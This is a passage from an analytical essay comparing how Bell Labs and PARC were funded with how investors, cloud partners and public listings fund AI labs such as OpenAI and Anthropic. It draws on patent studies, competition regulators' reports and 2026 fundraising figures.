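Defenders of the old arrangement can accept all of these findings and still object to the conclusion, because the 1956 decree changed who could use Bell's discoveries but not how the research was funded. The local telephone companies kept paying the license fee. According to Watzinger and colleagues, Bell Labs grew from 6,000 employees in 1950 to 12,000 in 1960 and 15,000 in 1965, and AT&T's reported research spending stayed at about 0.5 percent of its revenue from 1949 to 1960. After the decree, AT&T built on its own patents a little less often and turned more of its research toward telephones, but it filed only slightly fewer patents than its earlier share in each field would have predicted.

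The researchers think regulation explains this mild reaction, since Bell Labs did not depend on patent income. An investor-financed lab would probably react more strongly. If a court ordered OpenAI or Anthropic to give away everything it had developed, its share price would fall and it would find it harder to pay for the next model. The decree is good evidence in favor of sharing research results, but it worked as well as it did partly because subscribers were still paying for Bell Labs.

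It also gives little support to investor financing as OpenAI and Anthropic practice it. Both companies sell access to their leading models but keep the weights secret. Customers can build products with the models, much as small companies did with Bell's patents, but they pay for every use and cannot take the technology apart. A secretive lab with competitors may bring its discoveries to market quickly without spreading them in the way that helped newcomers in the 1950s.

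The same objection applies to PARC's spin-offs. Venture investors paid to turn Ethernet into a product after Xerox had funded the years of work that showed it was worth making. The combined value of 3Com and Adobe measures how well investors commercialize research but leaves out what the research cost. OpenAI and Anthropic also began with research that a dominant company had funded, because both build on the transformer, the neural network design that Google researchers published in 2017.

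The breakup of the Bell System in 1984 is a better test, because it ended the license fee as well as AT&T's control of the local telephone companies. In *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation*, Watzinger and Schnitzer (2022) compared patents in the fields where Bell had been active with patents in similar fields where it had not. After the breakup, inventors in the United States filed about 19 percent more patents a year in Bell's fields than the comparison predicted, with a margin of error from 7 to 31 percent. This came to 1,065 additional patents a year between 1982 and 1990, after subtracting a loss at Bell itself of about 107 a year, or 24 percent. The number of Bell's most important patents did not fall.

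Other inventors also tried a wider range of approaches. The number of narrow technical categories with at least one new patent grew by about 9 percent relative to the comparison fields, probably because these inventors could now find buyers. The local telephone companies bought 92 percent of their equipment from Western Electric in 1982 but only 58 percent in 1986. The number of companies making telephone equipment rose from 259 to 403 between 1982 and 1987. This fits the result of the 1956 decree, which made patents free without opening the telephone companies to other suppliers and produced nothing new in telephones.

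The breakup study is the strongest evidence that competition gets more out of research, but its patent count stops in 1990, when AT&T still owned Bell Labs and could afford to keep much of it going. An invention patented in 1988 might have relied on physics research that telephone subscribers had paid for in 1970. Patents are also a poor measure of basic research, since a new theory or a better understanding of crystals may not lead to one for decades. Butler wrote that competition after the breakup brought innovations to market far faster, but that they became "increasingly incremental".

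### Who took over from the corporate lab

*A theory of the US innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi, 2019) traces both the rise and the fall of the large corporate lab to the growth of universities. Universities first trained the scientists whom companies hired. Later, university research led to startups whose inventions large companies could buy, which made keeping their own scientists less attractive. Antitrust and impatient shareholders also play a part in this account, but even a secure monopoly would have had less reason to run a Bell Labs in 1990 than in 1950.

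The result is a division of labor in which universities do most of the science, startups use venture capital to turn some of it into inventions, and established companies buy and market the results. According to Noahpinion, following Arora and colleagues, large companies now do science mainly so they can recognize what is worth buying.

In *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, from the Fuqua School of Business, Arora says investor-backed startups have worked well in medicines and software. A drug company can show investors that it has passed one trial after another, and a software company quickly learns from customers whether its product is good. This financing works badly for something like a new carbon material, when nobody knows how to make it at scale or who will want it. Such a project can take longer than investors will wait, and the startup may find no large company that still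 employs scientists able to judge its work.

Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2019), in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, therefore doubt that small companies can fully replace the old laboratories. They argue that the new arrangement may have produced more university science but slowed, at least for a time, its conversion into products. In a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Has the division of labor hindered knowledge integration and productivity growth?* (2019), they explain that university researchers tend to follow their curiosity, so somebody else has to combine and adapt the results before they are useful. Corporate labs did this by having people from many fields work on one practical problem. Bell Labs may have been unusually good at turning science into working technology, even though AT&T was sometimes slow to sell it, as with Hickman's answering machine.

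Arora gives Google's machine translation as an example of a project no startup could take on, because it needed linguists, programmers, database designers and engineers who could design a new chip. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised enough money to assemble such teams, so they avoid one of the limits he describes. They also have the advantage of working in software. Their success shows that investors will fund research on the scale of Bell Labs when the results sell quickly, but a new material or a new kind of reactor would be a much harder test of investors' willingness to fund research.

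## The case that the money still comes from dominant companies

Several investors in OpenAI and Anthropic are dominant companies. Google makes most of its money from search and other advertising, Amazon from online shopping and cloud computing, Microsoft from software and cloud computing, and Nvidia from AI chips. Some of their profits reach the two labs through share purchases, discounted computing and chip deals. The labs' financing may therefore differ less from that of Bell Labs and PARC than it appears to, because companies that dominate other markets are still paying for the research.

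Xerox is a closer precedent than Bell Labs. When Google buys $10 billion of Anthropic's shares, the money comes from profits that could have gone to Google's own shareholders, just as PARC's budget came from copier profits. Google has no regulator that lets it recover the cost from people who use its search engine, as AT&T did from telephone customers. But Xerox owned PARC outright, while Google owns only part of Anthropic. The strength of the comparison depends on how much the new backers contribute and what they can demand in return.

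### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It is based on information that the FTC, which enforces competition law, ordered the five companies to provide in January 2024. By January 2025, according to public reports, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

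All three cloud companies stood to gain if their partner became more valuable. Press reports described revenue sharing in each partnership, and internal documents confirmed it in at least two. The shared revenue reportedly included the labs' direct sales of access to their models. Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits reportedly had a high cap of $92 billion.

Their rights to influence the labs varied more. At least one cloud company's executives could advise its partner lab, and at least one company received advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had a non-voting observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, and one person sat on both companies' boards for more than three years. One contract effectively stopped a lab from releasing a new model before it was available on the partner's cloud, or from directly offering customers a substantially better model than the partner's cloud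 did. The staff had to protect trade secrets, so readers often cannot tell which company had which right.

The labs also had to spend much of the investment with the investor. In 2023 Anthropic agreed to spend $4 billion on Amazon's cloud over five years, as much as Amazon was then investing. In their April 2026 agreement, Anthropic promised to spend more than four times the most that Amazon would newly invest. One cloud company said publicly that separate teams had negotiated its investment and its cloud contract, but internal documents from more than one company linked the two. Another document noted that the company risked little, because it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if the lab ran out of money.

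Some of the investors also wanted the research. At least one saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own models became competitive, and one planned to train its models on its partner's output. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft had "all of the rights to continue the innovation". Microsoft got those rights by contract, whereas Xerox had such rights to PARC's work because it owned the lab.

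These findings about contracts are firmer than the staff's views on how the contracts might affect competition. Commissioner Ferguson voted to publish the report but objected to its section on possible effects. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he argued that a quick study of three deals could not support such speculation, and told readers to skip the section or read it "with tremendous skepticism". The staff themselves had written that analyzing competition was beyond the report's scope.

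### How British regulators measured influence

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) asked whether the same investors had gained enough power over the labs for the deals to count as mergers. UK law distinguishes three levels of power over a company. An investor with material influence can affect the company's commercial policy, for instance by vetoing a proposal. One with de facto control can decide that policy in practice, and one with a controlling interest has the votes to decide it.

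The CMA closed all three cases without an in-depth investigation, but for different reasons. In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA had no power to review the deal because Anthropic's UK revenue was below £70 million and the CMA found no market in which the two companies together supplied a quarter of the UK total. It never decided how much influence Amazon had.

Google's case did depend on influence, and the CMA concluded in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares, had no seat on the board and supplied computing without an exclusive contract. It could consult Anthropic's managers on significant business issues, but other investors had the same or similar rights.

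Microsoft came closest to being a parent company. It acknowledged that it had been able to influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The CMA judged in *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) that this influence was high but short of control. Microsoft had few formal governance rights and could not appoint a director. Its influence came largely from being OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing and from holding an exclusive license to most of OpenAI's technology, though not to AGI.

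Two proposed deals from early 2023 give some idea of how this worked. OpenAI approached Microsoft about collaborating with a software company whose product competed with one of Microsoft's, and the collaboration did not go ahead. The CMA removed confidential details from its account, so it is unclear whether Microsoft blocked it. Apple also wanted to build ChatGPT into its devices, and Microsoft seems to have been content with that deal, which OpenAI later made.

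When the CMA found in March 2025 that Microsoft did not control OpenAI, it relied partly on recent changes to their partnership. Microsoft had announced in January that it had given up its exclusive right to supply most of OpenAI's new computing capacity in favor of a right of first refusal. It also let OpenAI pursue Stargate, a data-center project with SoftBank, Oracle and MGX that planned to invest an initial $100 billion. The CMA said the partnership could still raise competition concerns. In July 2025, a separate CMA inquiry into cloud services recommended that the regulator consider special rules for Amazon and Microsoft.

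### How much of the capital came from dominant companies

Published figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the labs' capital came from dominant companies. For each lab, the estimate divides what Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia put into shares and convertible notes by everything the lab raised. SoftBank counts as an outside investor because it is mainly an investment company. For Anthropic's listing, the estimate includes all $26 billion from the seven suppliers that bought non-voting shares. This slightly overstates the dominant companies' contribution, since AMD and Micron have larger rivals.

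| Lab and stage | Total raised ($bn) | From dominant companies ($bn) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced by the end of 2025 | 59.6 | 13.8 | 23% |
| OpenAI, announced by March 2026 | 181.6 | 93.8 | 52% |
| Anthropic, before its listing | 141 | 30.6–45.6 | 22–32% |
| Anthropic, after its listing | 258.6 | 56.6–71.6 | 22–28% |
| Anthropic, if all promised money arrives | 294–309 | 107 | 35–36% |

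OpenAI's total consists of Microsoft's first $13 billion and the rounds of October 2024, March 2025 and March 2026, but leaves out donations and smaller share sales. Investors may not have paid these announced sums in full. Microsoft's filing, which the FTC staff quoted, calls the $13 billion "total funding commitments". Amazon and Nvidia may still owe part of the $80 billion they pledged in 2026. If they had paid none of it yet, and the $80 billion were excluded from the total, dominant companies' share would be only about 14 percent.

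For Anthropic, the lower figure before the listing combines $18 billion from Amazon, $2.55 billion from Google up to January 2025 and about $10 billion that Google paid in 2026. The higher figure also includes the Nvidia and Microsoft pledges of November 2025, worth up to $15 billion, because it is unclear how much of this they have paid. The last row also includes $15 billion still to come from Amazon and $20 billion that Anthropic can request from Google, both subject to conditions. In June, Fortune (2026) put Google's April pledge at up to $40 billion, four times what Google had paid under it, so headlines about such deals don't reliably show where a lab's money came from.

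Dominant companies have supplied about half of OpenAI's announced capital and roughly a quarter of Anthropic's. In 1982 AT&T and its subsidiaries paid for all of Bell Labs' work except government contracts, which made up 3 percent of its budget. Amazon and Google own a larger share of Anthropic than they supplied of its capital, because they bought some of their shares when the company was worth far less. Before the listing, Anthropic projected that the two would together own 28 percent of the company after it.

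The estimate also leaves out help other than investment. FTC staff found that some of the labs' discounts on computing were far larger than those the cloud companies advertised, though the staff did not compare them with the discounts other big customers negotiate privately. Cape Fear Advisors describes a financing vehicle, with about $35 billion of debt, that bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Broadcom has guaranteed $29 billion of this debt, so the lenders can rely on Broadcom's credit as well as Anthropic's.

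### What a parent can do and an investor cannot

Investing in a lab gives these companies less power over it than a parent company has. Xerox could cut PARC's budget in any year, replace its director, decide which of its inventions to sell, or close it. Google has the same powers over Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory. A minority investor can stay out of the next funding round, hold back money if the lab fails to meet a condition, or sell its shares. To get anything more, it has to bargain with the lab, and the result depends on how easily the lab could replace what the investor provides.

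Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor in November 2023, but it did not make the decision to dismiss the chief executive, as a parent company normally would. OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman on November 17, and Microsoft heard less than an hour before the public did. Microsoft responded by hiring Altman to run a new laboratory and offering a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted one. A large majority of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. OpenAI announced his return on November 21.

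The CMA concluded that Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but that OpenAI's executives and staff also played an important part. Microsoft got the outcome it had backed. An investor that can offer money, computers and jobs can be very powerful in a crisis, even without the right to give orders.

Having several backers reduces each one's influence. In October 2024 OpenAI raised money from Thrive Capital and others and arranged a $4.4 billion credit line with a group of banks. The CMA thought this made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft. Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so if one asks too much, it can go to another. Its contract with Google also limits Google's stake to 15 percent, according to Fortune.

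The labs' backers share some interests. Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia have each invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic. They may compete over whose chips or data centers a lab uses, and that competition can get the lab better terms. But all three earn more when a lab uses more computing, so none has much reason to want it to buy less. Long contracts also make it harder to switch suppliers. Anthropic will owe Amazon its minimum payments even if Google offers a lower price.

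Sales to customers have reduced Anthropic's dependence on investors more than having rival backers has. Its revenue was running at about $9 billion a year at the end of 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors, and had grown ninefold by the end of October 2026. A company that nearly covers its running costs from sales can more easily refuse an investor's terms, although many of Anthropic's sales go through its investors' cloud marketplaces.

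OpenAI still needs investors to cover its losses. Augment Pulse cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had revenue of roughly $5.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and an operating margin of around −122 percent. At that margin, revenue covered about 45 percent of OpenAI's costs.

### What the new backers will wait for

Bell Labs also had a largely guaranteed market in the local telephone companies. The dominant companies that invest in OpenAI and Anthropic do not give them a comparable guarantee. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that training the world's best model is enormously expensive but that matching it six months later is cheap. If so, no lab can expect to rely on revenue from one model for long. The paper analyzes AI models separately from chips and cloud computing, so the labs' suppliers could remain dominant even if it is right about the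 labs.

Dominant companies therefore still supply some of the money, but they mostly bargain with the labs instead of controlling them as a parent company would. In that bargaining, computing power can matter more than shares. Dominant companies can still afford to wait for a lab to make a profit, but some have already gained from rising valuations. Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pretax gains on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Fortune, about twice what it had invested by then.

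But much of the money Amazon and Google have yet to invest in Anthropic depends on growth in its computing capacity and revenue. A lab can lose money for years on such terms as long as it keeps growing. AT&T's license fee funded Bell Labs every year, whether or not the lab had produced anything that sold.

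## How long investors wait for research to pay

People who call a funder patient can mean that it has a long research horizon (the time it will wait between paying for research and seeing a return), that its money arrives reliably every year, or that it lets researchers choose their own problems. Bell Labs had all three advantages, but a laboratory can have some without the others. PARC's scientists, for example, had freedom and time but no secure budget. OpenAI's investors have waited more than seven years for a profit, but OpenAI has had to keep asking them for more money.

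### A venture fund's deadline

A venture fund is usually a partnership that lasts about ten years, with a possible extension of a year or two, and it has to return its backers' money by the end. Its managers spend the first few years buying shares in young companies and the rest of the time looking for ways to sell them. If a fund buys shares in a lab during the fund's fourth year, it has about six years left to sell them. The research doesn't need to have made money by then, as long as a buyer believes it will.

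Anthropic fitted this timetable, listing on the stock market five and a half years after its first funding round. OpenAI took its first outside investment in 2019 and now plans to list in 2027. That would be late for a fund that was already a few years old in 2019, though such a fund could sell its shares privately. Sovereign funds and companies like Amazon have no such deadline, which is partly why they suit a lab that expects to lose money for a long time.

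Venture funds also rarely hand over all the money at once. They pay for enough work to reach the next sign of progress and then decide whether to continue. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a one-in-ten chance of creating a company worth $800 million. A fund that paid the full cost at the start would lose $20 million on average:

0.1 × 800 − 100 = −20

Now suppose the first $10 million of work reveals whether the idea is sound, and the fund pays the other $90 million only if it is:

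0.1 × (800 − 90) − 10 = 61

The project now earns $61 million on average, although its chance of success is the same. Staged funding therefore lets investors support very risky research, as long as they learn something from the first stage about whether the project will work. It doesn't protect them when the early work provides no such information, as often happens in basic research. A fund that had paid Bardeen and Brattain to build an amplifier might well have stopped paying them during the year or more they spent on the physics of surfaces.

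### What a listing does to research

A listing frees a lab from the fund's deadline but gives it shareholders who see its results every quarter. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, measured how listing affects a company's research by comparing companies that filed to list and went ahead with companies that filed and then withdrew. Comparing the same company before and after its listing would be misleading, because companies often list just after a breakthrough and would probably have had a less impressive few years anyway. Andrews (2013), in a summary for Stanford's business school, reports that the sample included nearly 2,000 companies, which filed between 1985 and 2003, and nearly 40,000 patents.

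Companies that withdraw may still differ from those that go ahead, so Bernstein relied on chance movements in the stock market. After filing, a company spends a few months finding buyers for its shares. If the Nasdaq falls during the first two months, the company is more likely to call off the sale, however good its research is. Bernstein could therefore compare companies that filed in the same year but faced different markets. As a check, he looked at Nasdaq movements outside this period and found that they had no effect on a company's later research.

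He judged a patent by its citations, like Watzinger and colleagues in their work on Bell's patents, dividing its citation count by the average for patents from the same year and field. A patent with 12 citations scores 1.5 if comparable patents average 8.

On this measure, going public lowered the quality of a company's patents by about 40 percent over five years. The number of patents did not change, so the companies seem to have done as much research as before but moved toward safer projects. According to Andrews, inventors were about 18 percent more likely to leave a company that had gone public, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48 percent.

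Newly listed companies made up for some of the loss by hiring new inventors and buying other businesses for their technology. Within five years, almost a third of their patents were purchased, and these were better than the ones they produced themselves. Inventors who left often started their own companies. Bernstein's study therefore shows that listing weakens research inside the company, but not that it reduces research in the economy as a whole.

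Bernstein considered several explanations, including that a company with new capital may concentrate on selling what it has already invented. But he found some evidence that managers worried about their jobs and chose projects that were easy to explain to shareholders. A draft of the study, *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (Bernstein 2011), found a smaller drop in quality, and fewer departures, at companies whose chief executive also chaired the board and was therefore harder to dismiss. The management scholar Vikas Aggarwal similarly told Knowledge at Wharton that in a listed company "you lower your tolerance for failure", while a private one can experiment without anyone finding out whether it worked.

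The 40 percent figure doesn't apply directly to Anthropic. Bernstein's method measures the effect on companies that would have cancelled their listing in a bad market. Anthropic went ahead two weeks after the Nasdaq Composite had fallen 5.5 percent in a day, a drop that The Next Web reported. OpenAI, which has postponed its listing, looks more like the companies he studied. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, because the labs publish much of it as papers or keep it secret. Anthropic also had investors to satisfy before it listed. Amodei was already complaining about commercial pressure in February 2026, so listing may have changed Anthropic less than it changed a small technology company in the 1990s.

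### Founders who cannot be outvoted

Anthropic's founders have much stronger protection than a chief executive who chairs the board. Amodei and six others hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share, according to Wise (2026) in *Anthropic IPO Live*. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described the extra votes as a way to help insulate the company's leaders from outside shareholder pressure. If Bernstein is right that managers choose safe projects because they fear for their jobs, this arrangement should make Anthropic's leaders more willing to choose risky ones.

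In *How Dual Class Share Structures Affect Innovation* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), Lindsay Baran, Arno Forst and Tony Via tested the idea on companies whose insiders have more votes than their shares alone would give them. They matched these companies with others that had similar patents in progress when they went public. The insider-controlled companies later filed more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often. Their executives also filed more patents in their own names, which the law allows only if they worked on the invention.

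The benefit appeared only in companies that were short of money, and it lasted about five years after the listing, which for Anthropic would mean until late 2031. Anthropic has a reserve of about $240 billion but has promised to pay out far more than that, so it is hard to say whether it counts as short of money. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* reports that about 35 percent of companies listing in 2025 had unequal voting rights, up from 10 percent in 2000, but that researchers still disagree about whether such shares add value. Some companies without them also avoid becoming cautious. *Innovation Imprinting* (Wies, Moorman and Chandy, 2022) describes a pronounced slump in risky innovation at most companies after listing, but some avoid it.

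Shareholders cannot dismiss founders who control the vote, but investors who dislike a long research project can still sell their shares, lowering the price and making it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money. Founder control therefore protects long-term research best when the company does not need to raise money for several years.

### Slow research and patient owners

Even an owner with complete control can have good reason to avoid slow research. Budish, Roin and Williams studied this problem in cancer drugs in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* American regulators usually require a company to show that a drug helps patients live longer before it can sell the drug. A trial can show this quickly in patients with advanced cancer, but may take a decade or more in patients with early cancer, because most of them will live for years anyway.

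Meanwhile the company's patent is running out. A patent lasts 20 years, and the company usually applies for it soon after discovering the drug, long before it can start selling. The number of years in which it can sell without competition is therefore:

N = 20 − T

A drug patent lasts 20 years from the application, so a drug approved 6 years later has 14 protected years on the market, while one approved after 15 years has only 5. Even an owner who was happy to wait would prefer the faster drug, as impatient shareholders would. Budish and colleagues treat impatience and the fixed patent term as separate causes that push companies toward shorter trials.

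Drug companies do far more research on late-stage cancer than on early-stage cancer or prevention. Longer trials might be the reason, but early cancer might also be harder to treat, or patients might want those drugs less. Leukemia and lymphoma provide a test because regulators generally accept a patient's blood cell count as an early sign that a drug works, so trials for less deadly forms need not take longer. The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) reports that between 1973 and 2003, survival improved for both the more and the less deadly forms of these two cancers. For other cancers, the gains were concentrated among the most deadly. Budish and colleagues estimate that the missing drugs would be worth tens of billions of dollars a year to American patients.

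AI labs have no ten-year trials, and no regulator makes them wait that long to sell a model, but some of their research still produces results much sooner than the rest. A training run can show within weeks whether a change makes a model better at writing code, while a different way of building AI might take years to match existing models at anything. A lab also has little time to earn money from a leading model before competitors catch up, much as a patent's expiry limits the time its owner has to profit. Anthropic's founders face this problem however many votes they hold, while AT&T avoided it because it had no competitors.

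Budish and colleagues' preferred remedy is to find more early signs of success, like the blood cell count. If AI researchers could show early that an unfamiliar method was likely to work, investors who pay in stages and shareholders who focus on quarterly results would both find it easier to fund. But early signs can also mislead. For example, a lab that judges new ideas by current benchmarks will favor those that resemble current models.

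### OpenAI's search for money in 2026

Even if investors are willing to pay for a long project, their money may not be available the next year. The best recent test of this is OpenAI's fundraising in 2026. In June the company was considering delaying its listing until 2027 because swings in technology shares had worried its advisers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Weighs Delay of IPO as Tech Stock Volatility Rattles Advisers* (2026). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, was also holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion, as Dina reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* (2026).

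By September, private investors were offering to invest in OpenAI at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, but the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*. AI shares fell in October on a report that OpenAI's revenue was running well below what investors had believed, and fell again in early November. Deutscher (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* that investors wired OpenAI $11 billion on November 6, the day after the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent. OpenAI could still receive up to $9 billion more.

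OpenAI had hoped to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. After investors showed less interest than it expected, it cut the target to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, left the round open for other investors and delayed its IPO to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Its annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026).

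Despite these reports, the prices suggest that OpenAI was not desperate for money. Investors had valued the company at $852 billion in March. In September it asked them for a valuation 64 percent higher, and by November some had agreed to $1.25 trillion, a 47 percent increase. Raising $20 billion at that price means giving new investors 1.6 percent of the company, compared with 2.3 percent at March's valuation. OpenAI could probably have raised the full amount by accepting a lower price, but chose to take less money for the time being. It could still raise money after AI shares fell, but at greater expense.

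### How long the money lasts

A company's runway is how long its cash lasts at its present rate of loss:

runway = cash / yearly loss

In 2025 OpenAI spent $21 billion more than it took in. At that rate the $11 billion it raised in November would last

11 / 21 = 0.52 years

or just over six months. The full $20 billion would last a little over eleven months. Bell Labs' managers, who received their share of telephone revenue every year, had no need to make such a calculation.

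The six-month figure helps in judging the size of the November round, but it would be badly wrong as a forecast of when OpenAI runs out of money. It leaves out the cash OpenAI already had, including whatever remained of the $122 billion that investors promised in March. Even if Amazon and Nvidia had paid none of their $80 billion share of that round, the other $42 billion would have covered two years of losses at the 2025 rate, and the full amount would have covered almost six. The loss also includes some costs that use no cash, such as paying employees in shares.

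A fast-growing company also doesn't lose the same amount each year. If it has $100 billion and loses $25 billion in the first year, the formula gives a runway of four years. But if the loss doubles every year, the company runs out of money three months into the third year. OpenAI's loss could also shrink. Its revenue is now at an annual rate of $50 billion, compared with $13 billion in 2025. That would more than cover everything it spent in 2025, so its present loss depends on how much its costs have grown since. Radar Digital's *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (2026) puts OpenAI's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's.

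Future bills are also missing. Deutscher cites a July report in The Information that OpenAI had committed more than $665 billion to chips and data centers. The $11 billion would cover less than 2 percent of that. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that few other industries would tolerate the ratio of debt to income at most commercial frontier labs. Lenders, unlike shareholders, can demand repayment on a fixed date.

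The formula doesn't work for Anthropic because its operations generated cash in the first half of 2026. The danger for Anthropic is its compute commitments, and the listing helped by giving it money in advance. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that Google's purchase of shares also replaced an uncertain payment with a certain one. Google paid about $10 billion in cash, and in exchange the amount Anthropic could later request from it, subject to conditions, fell from $20 billion to $10 billion.

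A company that is running low on cash can end up doing less long-term research even if its investors never ask it to. It can cut a project that might pay off in ten years without losing any revenue this year, but if it cut work on its next model, it would soon lose customers. The more often a lab has to raise money, the more often it faces this choice.

### Investors who pay for labs with nothing to sell

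Some investors have put large sums into labs with no revenue. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, left in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with two others that June. The company said its only goal was to build an AI that can do everything people can do without threatening them. That September it had ten employees and raised $1 billion at a valuation of about $5 billion. In April 2025 it raised another $2 billion at $32 billion, from the investment firm Greenoaks, Google's parent company, Nvidia and others, according to IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the Wall Street Journal.

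Nvidia invested further in Safe Superintelligence in July 2026, after the company let it see some of its closely guarded research. Both companies called the investment substantial. Safe Superintelligence said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within twelve months, according to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that by late August the company had raised $7 billion in total and might have been close to showing its first product.

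Other investors have made similar bets. Quartz reported that Periodic Labs, which William Fedus left OpenAI to lead, started with more than $300 million to build AI systems that can run physical experiments. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab, which also received money from Nvidia and released its first AI model in July 2026. *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (Rojas, 2026) describes a company with no product or customers that raised $1 billion in nine months. Its investors valued it at $6 billion, or roughly $250 million per employee.

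Sutskever's investors paid for research without a product plan, much as Xerox did at PARC, which suggests that venture capital doesn't always demand quick profits. They also gave him more freedom than most corporate scientists have, since no existing business needed his results.

But these investors have not yet had to wait long. Safe Superintelligence was two and a half years old in December 2026, while the managers of Bell Labs could look 10 or 20 years ahead. The first investors' shares also rose about sixfold in value on paper within seven months. An investor whose stake grows that fast can be patient about products. Their patience would be tested more if the valuation stopped rising for five years while the research continued.

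Investors can also get their money back even if the research fails. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* predicted in November 2025 that promising startups without enough resources might sell themselves to the giants, which have the money and infrastructure to develop their ideas. A few well-known researchers can be worth a great deal to Google or Meta whether or not their project works. An investor in such a team is betting partly on demand for its members, which may last only as long as the current AI boom.

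OpenAI's backers have shown a different kind of patience, because they could see evidence that the research was working while they waited for profits. OpenAI's revenue and the ability of its models kept growing, and despite the company's loss in 2025, they invested more the next year at a much higher valuation.

### Researchers who leave to do other work

Investors' patience helps a scientist only if the lab's managers are patient too. Axios reported that several leading figures had grown dissatisfied with their jobs at large technology companies. It also reported that many of the new labs were working on subjects their founders thought those companies had neglected, including AI safety and models of the physical world. According to Quartz, Periodic Labs hired more than 20 researchers from OpenAI, Meta and Google.

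In Bernstein's study, too, important inventors left and were likely to start new companies. But OpenAI's researchers left while it was still private, so going public can't have caused their departures. Money from outside investors doesn't explain the departures from Meta either. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, clashed with the company's leaders over the direction of research and left to work on models that can reason about the real world. Meta pays for its research from advertising revenue, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, controls most of the votes. LeCun therefore had nearly everything defenders of the old corporate lab want from a funder, except the freedom to set the agenda. Founder control protects the founder's research plans, which may differ from the scientists'.

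Researchers who leave are also a biased sample. Those who start a company have to explain to investors why nobody else is doing the work, and those content in their jobs have less reason to speak to reporters. Many also left for a large stake in a new business. Still, the move of 20 experienced people to a lab for physical experiments is some evidence that they could not do this work as well in their previous jobs. Investors made the move possible by paying for the new lab, whereas a scientist who disagreed with the managers of Bell Labs in 1960 had fewer places to go.

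### After the secure money ended

The history of other corporate labs suggests that a stock market listing alone does not end long-term research. In the 1960s DuPont, a listed chemical company, published more papers in the American Chemical Society's journals than MIT and Caltech combined, according to Quartz. Between 1985 and 2015, basic research fell from 30 percent of American companies' research spending to less than 20 percent. Quartz attributes the decline to a change in how companies were managed, led by Jack Welch at General Electric, that required every division to justify itself with immediate profits. Shareholders in the 1960s could also sell whenever they liked, but managers did not yet run their companies to please them every quarter.

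Bell Labs managers found it harder to defend long-term research soon after the license fee ended in 1984, as Michael Riordan described, but AT&T kept funding the laboratory. IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *After Bell Labs* describes how telephone companies concentrated on customers and networks and left most new technology to suppliers such as Ericsson, Huawei and Nokia, which now owns Bell Labs. Marcus Weldon, a former president of the laboratory, estimates that its research staff has fallen from more than 1,200 to about 600 since he left in 2021. A Nokia spokesperson replied that Bell Labs was still a deeply important part of the company. The figure of 1,200 is close to the 1,300 researchers that MIT Technology Review gives for the Bell System's laboratory, although the two counts may not cover the same kinds of work.

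PARC's decline was also slow. Xerox made it a separate subsidiary in 2002, and it began looking for outside clients to pay for research. In 2023 Xerox donated it to SRI International, a nonprofit research institute. By then Xerox had supported the laboratory in some form for more than fifty years, through several crises in the copier business. A large parent company can keep funding a laboratory through bad years even after it loses confidence in the research. OpenAI has no such parent, so in bad years it would have to cut its research or find new investors before its cash ran out.

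## What safety work receives under each kind of funding

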